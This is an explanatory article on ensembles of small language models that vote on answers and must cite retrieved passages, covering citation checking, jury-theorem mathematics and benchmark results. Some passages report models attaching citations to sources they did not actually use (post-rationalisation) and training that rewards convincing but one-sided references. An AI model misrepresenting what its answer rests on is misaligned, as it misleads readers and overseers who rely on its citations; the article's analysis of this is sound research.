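# Ensembles of small language models that must cite their sources

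## What does it mean to run many small models and require citations?

An ensemble of small language models with required citations answers questions with several cheap models instead of one expensive one. A language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time, following patterns it learned in training. Its size is its number of parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts, and a small model has up to about 10 billion of them. The models all answer the same question and must cite evidence for their statements. An ordinary program then checks the citations and combines the answers into one. Developers hope that the group will make fewer mistakes than a single model, and that readers who aren't experts will be able to check the answer against its sources. Researchers have mostly tested for these two benefits separately.

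### Five models and five passages

Suppose someone asks who first climbed Mont Blanc, and in what year. A search step, known as retrieval, fetches five passages from a document collection and places them, numbered, in the input of five small models. Passage 1, from a history of mountaineering, records that Jacques Balmat and Michel-Gabriel Paccard reached the summit on 8 August 1786. Passage 2 sketches Paccard's life as a doctor in Chamonix and leaves out the climb. Passage 3 describes the reward that the Geneva scientist Horace-Bénédict de Saussure offered for a first ascent. Passage 4 covers the mountain's height and geology. Passage 5 comes from a careless travel page that credits Saussure with the first ascent, in 1787. (He did climb Mont Blanc that year, but he was not the first.)

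Each model, or member of the ensemble, must put a passage number after every claim, a claim being one checkable statement. This question calls for two, the names and the year. Here is an invented set of replies, in which each member puts the same number after both claims:

| Member | Answer | Passage cited | Where the answer came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Balmat and Paccard, 1786 | 1 | Passage 1 |
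| B | Balmat and Paccard, 1786 | 1 | Memory of training text |
| C | Balmat and Paccard, 1786 | 2 | Memory, prompted by Paccard's name in passage 2 |
| D | Saussure, 1787 | 5 | Passage 5 |
| E | Balmat and Paccard, 1786 | 7 | Passage 1 |

The program that combines the replies has no access to the last column.

### What counts as small

Researchers have not agreed on how small a small language model must be. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper linked to the chipmaker NVIDIA, defines one as a model that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one user. In 2025, most models below 10 billion parameters met that definition. Sood and Savelka (2026), in *Punching Above Their Weight*, found other papers using ranges of 100 million to 5 billion, 1 to 9 billion, and up to roughly 30 billion. They want a stricter limit of about 3 billion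 because of memory. At the common 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so a 3-billion-parameter model needs 6 to 7 gigabytes for its parameters alone, and an iPhone 17 has 8 gigabytes of memory. Llama 3.1 8B needs about 16 gigabytes, which is all the memory in a basic MacBook Air, though 8-bit storage halves that figure. A model near the 10-billion limit can therefore run on a good laptop but is too large for most phones.

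The label "small" needs care in the research literature. In *SLM-MUX*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2025) count a model with 27 billion parameters as small. Commercial models with names like "mini" or "flash" run on their makers' servers, and when the makers do not disclose a model's size, outsiders can describe it as lightweight but have no basis for calling it small.

### Several runs, several models

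The five members could be five different models, or one model run five times. A model usually picks each fragment of text partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had one model write out many lines of reasoning and kept the most common answer. They called the method a "self-ensemble" to distinguish it from ensembles of separately trained models. The models they tested had 20 to 540 billion parameters, so none were small.

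Running one model several times takes less memory than running several different models, because the runs share one copy of the parameters. Five different models the size of Llama 3.2 3B would take about 32 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, the entire memory of a desktop RTX 5090 graphics card, while one such model run five times would take 6.4 gigabytes. Loading the different models one at a time would also save memory, but it takes longer. The advantage of using different models is that they may make mistakes on different questions. The degree to which members of an ensemble are wrong on the same questions is their error correlation, and it limits how much voting can improve accuracy.

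Choosing models with different names does not guarantee a diverse ensemble, either. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of openly downloadable models, lists the ten most downloaded models with between 1 and 5 billion parameters as of 23 May 2026. Seven belong to Alibaba's Qwen family and three to Meta's Llama family. Someone who picked five by popularity could easily end up with closely related models.

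### Ways of combining the answers

A majority vote takes the answer that more than half the members give or, if no answer has a majority, the most frequent one. In the Mont Blanc example, it picks Balmat and Paccard by four to one. A weighted vote counts some members more than others. *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation* (2026) compares a plain count with one that weights each vote by its model's estimated reliability. Averaging of answer probabilities combines the models while they generate text. At each step, every model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment, and the program averages these probabilities before choosing one. Selection keeps one member's answer whole. The SLM-MUX method of Wang and colleagues runs each model several times, takes the answer of the model whose answers are most consistent across runs, and breaks ties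 by accuracy on a separate set of questions. Written synthesis passes some or all of the answers to a further model, which writes a new one.

Averaging requires access to the models' internal probabilities. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models*, a survey by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), describes a further obstacle: different models cut text into different fragments, so their probabilities cannot be matched until someone builds a shared vocabulary. Voting requires answers that a program can recognise as the same. This is easy with a name or a date, but with a page of prose the program first has to split each answer into claims and work out which claims match.

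Synthesizing several models' answers can produce sentences that no model wrote, with citations that no model attached to them, so the program has to check the citations again after merging the answers. Voting on short answers or selecting one answer avoids this problem because each claim keeps the citation that a model gave it.

### Three kinds of citation, three questions

A citation points from a claim to a source. A model with no documents in its input can only recall a reference from training, such as an author, a title or perhaps a link. A model given numbered passages can cite a passage by number or quote verbatim the words meant to support the claim. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviews 134 papers and counts 126 approaches that draw on outside documents and 25 that rely on what the model learned in training. In-text markers were the most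 common citation style, appearing in 62 per cent of studies, while 13 per cent of the papers aimed to produce quotations.

Citation coverage is the share of claims that carry a citation. A high citation count can mislead. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that was asked how long a character in a novel lies in a coma. Its answer has five citations, all attached to the novel's title and the word "novel", and none to "three months", the fact the reader wanted.

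A citation raises three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the model used it. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document was among those supplied to the model, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. It is more useful to keep these conditions separate and reserve "faithful" for the last, because a citation can meet some and fail others.

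Member E cites passage 7, which does not exist. A missing passage can't support an answer or shape it, but E's answer came from passage 1, which does support it, so only the passage number is wrong. A program can catch this error by checking the number against the list of passages. A reference recalled from memory takes more work to check, because someone has to search for the title before they can be sure it is invented.

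Member C's citation fails on support, which requires that the cited text alone establish the claim. Passage 2 exists, and Paccard's name in it prompted the answer, but a reader with only passage 2 could not tell who reached the summit. Checking support requires a person or a judge model, a language model that decides whether a text supports a claim.

Member B's citation points to a real passage that supports the claim, but the model did not rely on it. The model answered from its training and then attached a matching passage, which is called post-rationalisation. B's output is identical to A's, so no one can tell them apart by reading the text. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) reports roughly one citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions, while Wallat and colleagues found as many as 57 per cent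 in their experiment. A number after a claim is a weak form of self-reported attribution, the model's own statement of which sources its answer rests on, and it needs the same caution as any other self-report.

Member D's answer is wrong even though it passes all three checks. Passage 5 exists, it supports the claim, and the answer came from it. Citation checks detect claims that go beyond their sources, but not errors in the sources themselves.

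The result can therefore depend on whether the program checks citations before or after it counts votes. If it first discards every answer with a bad citation, it loses the correct answers from C and E, and a margin of four to one shrinks to two to one. If A had also printed a wrong number, the vote would be a tie between the right answer and Saussure. If the program counts first, Balmat and Paccard win four to one, and it can publish that answer with the citation that A and B share. But counting first can also elect an answer for which no member has a valid source, so the program needs a rule for withholding such answers.

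Small models are more likely to make clerical errors like E's. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building small models into a mobile game, describes output that had stray formatting, had field labels in the wrong language, or was cut off partway. Other output was perfectly formatted but had the wrong content. A program that expects a passage number in a fixed place will lose some good answers because they are badly formatted.

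### Why people want it, and where it came from

The most obvious reason to use small models is cost. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* reports, citing earlier work, that a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. Running five small models reduces that saving, since together they would cost between a sixth and a half as much as the large model, not counting the cost of checking.

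Small models can also run on the user's own machine, where they respond quickly, work offline and send nothing to an outside company, which matters to a clinic with patient notes or a law firm with client files. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) lists these benefits but warns that running a model locally does not guarantee privacy, because logs, poor disk security and usage reporting can still expose the data.

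The most ambitious reason to require citations is to help people oversee models. A person who has never heard of Paccard can read one sentence of passage 1 and see that it settles the question. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues made this argument early, in *WebGPT* (2021). Their system, built at OpenAI, was a version of GPT-3 that operated a text-only web browser. The model could issue a command to quote text, and if that text occurred on the current page, the program stored it as a reference with the page's title and domain. The model later wrote its answer from the question and the stored extracts. They argued that judging whether an extract supports a claim is easier than judging an arbitrary claim without one, which can take expertise and long research, and that different judges agree more often. They also warned that training on human ratings rewards references that look convincing, even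 where they give a one-sided picture of the evidence, and that citations make an answer look authoritative, so people may trust it too much. The argument is strongest for questions like the one about Mont Blanc, since judging support can itself take training when the source is a court ruling or a clinical trial.

A few months later, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) presented DeepMind's GopherCite, which made the pointer to the source more exact. The model, with 280 billion parameters, wrote a claim, a document title and a quote in a fixed format. While it wrote the quote, the software let it produce only text that occurred in the source, so it could not invent quotations. Human raters judged its answers to a set of factual questions both plausible and supported 80 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent when the system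 declined the third of questions on which it was least sure. The raters had to count an answer as supported only if the evidence was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true, and to reject any answer they knew was false. Under these rules, a rater who knew nothing of Alpine history would count D's answer about Saussure as supported and one who knew it would not, so the measure mixes support with truth.

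The format also fixed an order. With *c* standing for the retrieved documents, the model's probability of producing a given answer and quote splits into two factors:

P(answer, evidence | question, *c*) = P(answer | question, *c*) × P(evidence | answer, question, *c*)

The model generates the answer first, then a quote based on that answer. The documents are in the input from the start, so the answer may well depend on them, but the format doesn't force it to. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes no attempt to guarantee that the quote is the reason for the claim.

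Voting has a much longer history. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a jury deciding by majority becomes more reliable as it grows, provided that the jurors judge independently and each is right more often than not. In the 1990s, machine-learning researchers applied the idea to classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, and Chen and colleagues place ensembles of language models in that tradition. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same argument for repeated runs of one model, again provided that the runs are independent.

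WebGPT had already combined generating several answers with requiring citations. Each of its three main versions generated several answers with references, and a scoring model trained on human preferences picked one. The version with 175 billion parameters generated 64 answers, the one with 13 billion generated 16, and the one with 760 million generated 4. The smallest version was thus a small model run several times with citations required, but because all four answers came from the same model, a mistake it had learned in training could appear in every one.

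## When should a vote among models beat a single model?

The exact form of Condorcet's jury theorem applies to questions with two possible answers. It assumes that every member has the same chance of being right, above one half, and that members err independently, so one member's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. The majority's accuracy then rises with each pair of members added (an odd number avoids ties) and approaches 100 per cent. The theorem concerns only the votes, so it holds whether or not members cite sources.

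### Five equal members

Suppose five independent members are each right 70 per cent of the time. The majority is right when three, four or all five of them are:

P(majority right) = 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

There are 10 ways for exactly three of the five members to be right, and 5 ways for exactly four. Voting raises accuracy from 70 to 83.7 per cent. Three such members would reach 78.4 per cent, and fifteen would reach 95 per cent.

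Adding two members to a vote can change the result only when a single vote separates the two sides. If both new members are right, they correct a majority that was wrong by one vote, and if both are wrong, they overturn a majority that was right by one. Corrections are more common when each member is right more than half the time. When each is right less than half the time, the opposite holds and voting lowers accuracy. For example, five members who are each right 40 per cent of the time produce a majority that is right only 31.7 per cent of the time.

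Even a good vote can discard correct answers. The chance that at least one of the five 70-per-cent members is right is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8 per cent. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) separates this figure from the vote's accuracy because reaching it requires a way to recognise a right answer when only a minority gives it. Counting votes can't do this, though a citation check might sometimes.

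### When the best member does better alone

Condorcet assumed equally good members. Suppose instead that three independent members are right 90, 60 and 60 per cent of the time. The vote is right when all three are, when the strong member and one weak member are, or when both weak members are right and the strong one is wrong:

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324 + 0.432 + 0.036 = 0.792

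The group is right 79.2 per cent of the time, almost 11 percentage points below its best member's score. The two weak members overrule a right answer from the strong one on 14.4 per cent of questions, and correct a wrong one on only 3.6 per cent. For the vote to match the strong member, each of the other two would have to be right 75 per cent of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) identifies unequal ability as the main threat to the idea that larger groups are more reliable. A fair test of an ensemble therefore compares it with its best member, because the average member is much easier to beat.

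Weighting the votes can prevent this loss. If members err independently on a two-answer question, the best weight for each is the logarithm of its odds of being right, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). That gives the strong member a weight of 2.20 and each weak member 0.41, so it would take six weak members, all agreeing, to outvote the strong one. With two weak members, the weighted vote always follows the strong member and is right 90 per cent of the time, so the developer pays for two extra models without gaining any accuracy.

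*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that if models' errors are independent and the program combines their answers in the best possible way, the best group of a given size consists of the most accurate models available. Correlation between errors is therefore the only reason to pick a less accurate model over a more accurate one.

### How many votes do correlated members cast?

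Members of an ensemble can make the same mistakes even when they answer without seeing each other's replies. The Stanford entry makes this point about secret ballots, which stop voters from influencing each other but leave them with shared evidence and ways of thinking. Language models can share training text, a confusingly worded question can mislead all of them, and giving them the same documents adds another common influence.

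We can calculate how correlation between members affects a vote. Let *X* be 1 when a member is right and 0 when it is wrong. If each member is right with probability *p*, the variance of *X*, which measures how much it fluctuates from question to question, is *p*(1 − *p*). Let *r* be the correlation between any two members' values of *X*, so that *r* = 0 if they err independently and *r* = 1 if they are always right and wrong together. The covariance of those values is then *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

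The vote share is the sum of the *N* members' values divided by *N*. The variance of the sum contains *N* individual variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances. Dividing by *N*² gives

Var(vote share) = *p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)*r*] / *N*

For *M* independent members the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*M*. Setting the two expressions equal shows how many independent members would produce the same fluctuation:

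*M* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

This is the effective number of votes. As *N* grows, it approaches 1/*r* and never exceeds it.

| Correlation *r* | 5 members | 15 members | 100 members | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

When the correlation between members' errors is *r* = 0.5, fifteen members are worth about 1.9 independent votes, and adding more can never bring the total above 2. Going from five members to fifteen triples the compute and adds about a fifth of a vote.

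Fortuna and Bertalanič show that when a program averages its members' estimates of a quantity, the expected squared error is *b*² + σ²/*M*. Here *b* is the bias that all members share, σ² is the variance of one member's error, and *M* is the effective number of members, calculated from the correlation between their errors. Adding members reduces the second term but not the first. *M* is a less complete guide to the accuracy of a vote, which also depends on which questions the members get wrong together.

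### Two ensembles with the same correlation

Two ensembles might both have *r* = 0.5 and members that are each right 70 per cent of the time. In the first, all members give the same answer on half the questions and answer independently on the other half, with 70 per cent accuracy on each half. A vote among five members would be right 77 per cent of the time, and a vote among a very large group would approach 85 per cent.

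In the second ensemble, all members answer the same 54 per cent of the questions correctly. The other 46 per cent are misleading, and each member independently has only a 35 per cent chance of getting each of those right. A vote among five members would be right 65 per cent of the time, less often than one member alone. A very large group's accuracy would fall to 54 per cent, because the majority would get every misleading question wrong.

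A large vote is right on the questions where a typical member is more likely right than wrong, so its accuracy depends on how many such questions there are. Dietrich and Spiekermann use this fact in a later jury theorem, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that replaces Condorcet's assumptions with weaker ones. The theorem assumes that members are equally able, and that they are independent once the circumstances of the question are fixed. Their chance of being right may fall below one half on some questions, but it must exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. Larger groups are then at least as reliable as smaller ones, though usually not infallible however large they grow. The second ensemble does not meet this condition, because its members have a 35 per cent chance of being right on nearly half the questions and never have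 a 65 per cent chance to balance it.

Repeated runs of one model fit this description well, because each run on a given question is a fresh draw from the same set of probabilities. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that for such runs, *r* measures how much the model's chance of being right varies from one question to another. They also show that when there are two possible answers, the accuracy of a very large vote can differ from the average accuracy of one run by at most 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), in either direction. With *p* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.5, that is 21 percentage points. With *r* = 0.9 it is only 4, so a developer who measures a correlation that high has little to gain from more runs.

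### The error that more members cannot remove

Turkmen and colleagues assume a particular pattern of shared difficulty and calculate the error that remains in a very large group. In their model, each member has a hidden score on each question:

*Z* = √ρ × *U* + √(1 − ρ) × ξ

*U* describes how easy the question is for all the members, and ξ is a separate random term for each member. *U*, ξ and *Z* all follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between two members' hidden scores.

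Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, which gives the *x* for a given chance. A member answers wrongly when its score falls below Φ⁻¹(*e*), so its overall error rate is *e*.

On any one question *U* is fixed, so only the separate terms vary and the members err independently. Each is more likely wrong than right exactly when √ρ × *U* is below Φ⁻¹(*e*). A very large majority is wrong on those questions and right on the rest, so its error rate tends to

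Φ(Φ⁻¹(*e*) / √ρ)

For *e* = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(0.3) is −0.524. Dividing by 0.707 gives −0.742, and Φ(−0.742) is about 0.23. A group whose members are each wrong 30 per cent of the time is therefore still wrong at least about 23 per cent of the time, no matter how many members it has. Turkmen and colleagues prove this limit for the best possible rule for combining the answers, so no other rule can lower it. A simple majority reaches the same limit when the members are equally accurate and equally correlated.

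The ρ in this formula is the correlation between the models' hidden scores, while the *r* used to count effective votes is the correlation between their visible results, right or wrong. At an error rate of 30 per cent, a ρ of 0.5 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.32, and an *r* of 0.5 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.72 and a remaining error of about 27 per cent. Someone who measured *r* = 0.5 and used it as ρ would therefore expect more than twice the improvement that the formula gives with the correct ρ.

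The bell curve is an assumption too, although Turkmen and colleagues found that it closely reproduced how often twelve models, most of them large, failed together on medical questions. Whenever *e* is below one half, the formula gives a large group a lower error rate than a single member, so it cannot describe an ensemble like the second one above, where voting reduces accuracy. A developer who suspects that many questions are misleading needs to test the vote on questions with known answers.

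### Many possible answers

When a question has more than two possible answers, a vote can succeed even if each member is usually wrong. For example, five independent members might each be right 40 per cent of the time. If no two of them ever make the same mistake, two right answers are enough to win, and the right answer wins outright 66 per cent of the time. If every member that errs gives the same wrong answer, the right answer needs three votes and wins only 32 per cent of the time.

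List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended the jury theorem to this situation. Each member must vote independently, with the same probabilities, and be more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one. The right answer is then the likeliest to come first, and its chance of doing so approaches 100 per cent as the group grows. Their calculations show how much the spread of wrong answers matters:

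| Chances of choosing each answer, right answer first | 11 voters | 51 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 51% | 77% | 87% |
| 35%, 20%, 15%, 15%, 15% | 51% | 88% | 97% |

Each figure is the chance that the right answer gets more votes than any other. The voters in the second row are less accurate individually, but their mistakes are more scattered, and they do better as a group once there are 51 or more of them. With 11 voters, already a large number for an ensemble of models, the right answer wins only about half the time in both rows.

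The theorem fails when one wrong answer is more popular than the right one. If each member in the Mont Blanc example had a 50 per cent chance of naming Saussure and a 40 per cent chance of naming Balmat and Paccard, adding members would tend to make the group more likely to choose Saussure. Repeated runs of one model settle on the answer that model gives most often, right or wrong.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, call this problem "confabulation consensus". They worked with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and singled out the cases where most members were wrong but at least one had reasoned correctly. A majority vote gets all of these wrong by definition. Their method instead finds the step where the members' reasoning diverges and has another model compare the arguments there.

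The right answer can also lose a vote because models word it differently. If the program counting the votes treats "Balmat and Paccard" and "Paccard, with his guide Balmat" as different answers, the correct vote is split and the wrong answer, "Saussure", may win.

### One family, several votes

Models from one family often share training data and design, so they are especially likely to give the same wrong answer. Suppose three of five models come from one family and always agree, while the other two come from different families and err independently. Each model is right 70 per cent of the time. If each model gets one vote, the three related models always form the majority, so the ensemble is right 70 per cent of the time, no more often than a single model. If each family gets one vote instead, the three votes are independent and accuracy rises to 78.4 per cent.

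But giving each family an equal vote can also reduce accuracy. If the three related models were right 90 per cent of the time and the other two 60 per cent, the plain count would score 90 per cent and the family vote 79.2 per cent, as in the earlier example of a strong member with two weak ones. The weights need to reflect both how accurate a family is and how often its members give the same answers.

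*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested several ways of doing this on 17 models that answer questions about pictures. The models came from eight families and had 2 to 72 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over in detail to small text models. Five of them belonged to one family, Qwen2.5-VL. Models of the same family had an average correlation of 0.67. At that level, five models amount to about 1.4 effective votes, but a plain count gives them five.

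One of Bugaud's methods votes within each model family and then among the families, weighting both votes by accuracy. On one benchmark, it helped most with the 2.5 per cent of questions where the best model was right and the majority wrong. Ordinary accuracy-weighted voting scored zero on these, while the family vote scored 26 per cent. But the family vote lost 1.5 points on the 48 per cent of questions that the best model and the majority both got right, which nearly cancelled out the gains. A version that gave more weight to accurate families gained half a point overall on that benchmark. On another, which required reading text in pictures, it lost 0.6 points because the large Qwen family was especially good at reading.

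A gentler method keeps a single vote but gives models from larger families less weight. Bugaud divided each model's weight by its family size raised to the power 0.4, so a family of five counts as about 2.6 models. He also gave families with a strong member somewhat more influence. This method beat accuracy-weighted voting on all three of his benchmarks, but only by 0.2 to 0.3 points.

Choosing models only because they differ can also backfire. In the medical test by Turkmen and colleagues, a rule that penalised overlap too heavily selected models that were right only about 66 per cent of the time, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3 per cent. Choosing the most accurate models gave an error rate of 17.0 per cent, and choosing each new model for the information it added to the rest gave 16.3 per cent with five models. This last method needs enough questions with known answers to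 estimate how the models err together. Twelve models answering yes or no can produce 4,096 patterns of votes, many of them too rare to learn from, and results got worse when the researchers used all twelve. Correcting for model families needs much less data, because a developer usually knows in advance which models are related.

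## Do groups of small models beat a single model in experiments?

Groups of small models that combine their answers well usually beat their best member, mostly by two to five percentage points. A plain majority vote often doesn't beat the best member. Much of the advantage can disappear when the best member gets more compute.

A fair test needs three baselines. Comparing the group with its best member shows whether the other models contribute anything. Running that member repeatedly, with the same total computing as the group, shows whether the gain comes from using different models or just from more computing. Comparing the group with one larger model shows whether the larger model would have been a better choice. None of the studies below makes all three comparisons for one ensemble of small models.

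The groups in these experiments do not cite sources. Most of the questions have a single short answer, which makes votes easy to count. Many come from older public tests that the best current models have nearly solved, including GSM8K (school maths problems in words), MATH (competition maths) and ARC-Challenge (school science). A group of small models that improves from 84 to 88 per cent on GSM8K would still do worse than a large current model.

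### Keeping the most consistent model's answer

Wang and colleagues first tested SLM-MUX, which keeps the answer of the most consistent model, on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 27B and Mixtral 8×7B, with three runs each. Only the Llama model is below the 10-billion-parameter limit. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Test | Best member, one run | Best member, repeated runs | SLM-MUX |
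|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 56.8 | 58.0 | 61.8 |
| GPQA | 38.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| GSM8K | 84.2 | 86.8 | 87.8 |

SLM-MUX beat a single run of its best member on all three tests. Running that member repeatedly closed the gap on GPQA and most of it on GSM8K, where the remaining one-point gap is within the margin of error. On MATH the group stayed 3.8 points ahead, but that lead is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

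Wang and colleagues then searched five candidate models for pairs that complement each other. They scored each pair by the number of questions that at least one member got right, minus a penalty for questions where one member was consistently wrong and the other was right, because a confident mistake can displace a correct answer. For example, adding Llama 3.2 3B to Qwen2.5 7B would not help, because the Qwen model is better in every branch of maths they tested. The pairs they chose beat their better member by 2.2 to 4.5 points. Adding a third model lowered accuracy on GPQA and made no difference on GSM8K, but accuracy on MATH kept rising.

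With more runs per model, the best pairs beat the much larger Qwen2.5 72B by 5 points on GPQA and 3.3 on GSM8K, and nearly matched it on MATH. But five of the six pairs include a model with more than 10 billion parameters. The only pair of small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, scored 79.5 per cent on MATH, compared with 75.5 for a single run of the better of the two and 82.3 for Qwen2.5 72B.

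The 79.5 per cent score is slightly optimistic, because it is the highest of the scores obtained with different numbers of runs per model. Pooling all the runs of the same two models and taking the most common answer scored up to 79.2 per cent, so choosing by consistency did barely better than a vote. Wang and colleagues did not test repeated runs of Qwen2.5 7B alone in this comparison. The pair needs much less memory than the 72-billion-parameter model but doesn't necessarily use less computation, because five runs of each small model already use 75 billion parameters in total, counting each run separately.

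### Learning which members to trust

In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on 1,560 questions. A majority vote was right 63.0 per cent of the time, while the best model, Qwen2.5 3B, scored 75.0 per cent on its own. All votes counted equally, so the weak models repeatedly outvoted the best one. The weakest model scored 24.4 per cent, about what guessing would achieve on the four-option questions that made up most of the test.

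Accuracy rose to 71.4 per cent when the program let each model divide its vote among the options. It sampled eight answers from each model and split that model's vote in proportion to how often each option appeared. A control that drew the same eight samples but counted only each model's most common answer scored 63.1 per cent, so the improvement came from dividing the votes and not from the extra sampling.

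The program then weighted the models by reliability, which it estimated without an answer key. It starts by assuming that every model is right 60 per cent of the time and uses this to work out how likely each proposed answer is to be correct. It then re-estimates each model's reliability from how often the model backed the likely answers. These new estimates change which answers look likely, so the program repeats both steps until the numbers settle. A model's weight is

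*w* = ln(*πm* / (1 − *π*))

where *π* is its estimated reliability and *m* is the number of competing answers on the question. With two possible answers this is the log-odds weight from the previous section. The program estimated that the weakest model was right 23 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing among four options, so its support counted slightly against an answer.

Weighting the models by reliability, estimated without an answer key, brought the group to 76.9 per cent. The same rule scored 76.2 per cent when reliability was measured from an answer key, so the key brought no measurable benefit. This is useful to a developer with many questions but few verified answers.

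The group beat its best member by only 2.0 points. When that member also took the most common of eight answers on the arithmetic questions, the lead fell to 1.6 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.0 to 3.1. Most of the lead came from those 120 arithmetic questions, which made up less than 8 per cent of the test. The group scored 79.8 per cent on them and Qwen2.5 3B scored 59.8. On the 1,200 questions from ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the group and its best member scored almost the same.

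The group's advantage in arithmetic comes from OLMo 2 1B, which is poor at most subjects but scored 74.2 per cent on arithmetic, better than any other member. A rule that sends arithmetic to OLMo and everything else to Qwen2.5 3B would score 76.3 per cent overall, nearly as much as the whole group. On an earlier set of 360 questions, a third of them arithmetic, the group's lead was 11 points. A developer can't assume either lead will hold on a new task without knowing which subjects users ask about.

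The number of models in a group also mattered. Rozza and colleagues repeated the test on every subset of three, five and seven models. Groups of three scored 0.7 points below their best member on average, groups of five scored 1.3 points above it, and groups of seven scored 1.8 points above it.

The full group uses an average of 22.2 billion parameters per question, counting repeated runs. Qwen2.5 3B with eight runs on arithmetic uses about 4.6 billion, so the two were not compared at equal compute. Rozza and colleagues did not include a single model with about 20 billion parameters, which would have been a natural comparison. The group's probabilities also poorly predict when it is wrong. They averaged 99.1 per cent for the chosen answers, but only 76.9 per cent of those answers were right, so a developer who used the probabilities to decide when to withhold an answer would almost never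 withhold one.

### Asking disputed questions again

*RE-PRESENT* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on seven multiple-choice tests of medicine, maths, science and general knowledge. The models' average accuracy was 72.8 per cent. Choosing the best model separately for each test gave 77.7 per cent, which is a demanding baseline because no single model was best on every test. A majority vote gave 78.8 per cent and beat the best model on four of the seven tests.

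Multiplying the models' probabilities for each option, instead of counting votes, raised accuracy to 80.3 per cent. A model that gives all the options similar probabilities then has little effect on the result, but a single model that gives an option a probability close to zero can almost rule it out.

Xiong and colleagues then had the program repeat the 29 per cent of questions on which no more than three of the five models agreed. Each model saw these questions in two new forms, one with only the two leading options and one with all the options in reverse order. The models answered without seeing their earlier replies or each other's, and the program combined the new probabilities with the old ones. This raised accuracy to 81.5 per cent.

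The method works because language models are sensitive to the order of options. On the disputed questions, models that kept their answer in both new forms had been right 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 20.3 per cent for those that changed it in both. More computing alone doesn't explain the improvement, because drawing two more answers to the question in its original form added 0.1 points, while the two new forms added a little over one point.

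The researchers also ran five larger single models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters each. These averaged 81.1 per cent, and the best of them on each test averaged 85.3. The small group matched the typical larger model but scored 3.8 points below the best. Its five members have about 40 billion parameters in total, more than any of the larger models, so the best larger model may well have been cheaper to run as well as more accurate. Xiong and colleagues did not test one small model sampled repeatedly. They used only multiple-choice questions, and reordering options has no obvious equivalent when a model writes its own answer.

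### How often do models make the same mistake?

Shared mistakes made the vote less accurate in this experiment. If five models with these accuracies had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 84 per cent of the time instead of 78.8 per cent. Agreement still helped predict whether the majority was right. Its answer was correct 95.5 per cent of the time when all five models agreed, 81 per cent when one dissented and 57 per cent when they split three to two.

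In a test on Colombian law, a majority vote among 15 language models scored lower than four of the individual models. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave the models 305 multiple-choice questions. Most of the models were large, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and none is known to have fewer than 10 billion parameters. The best model was right 90.5 per cent of the time and the majority vote 84.3 per cent, although for 98.4 per cent of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

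The vote was far less accurate than it would have been with independent errors, because many of the models failed on the same questions. The models averaged about 75 per cent, and the majority of fifteen independent models with that average would be right about 98 per cent of the time. Individual scores ranged from 57.7 to 90.5 per cent, and the previous section showed that weak members can make a vote less accurate even when errors are independent, but that can't explain the whole shortfall.

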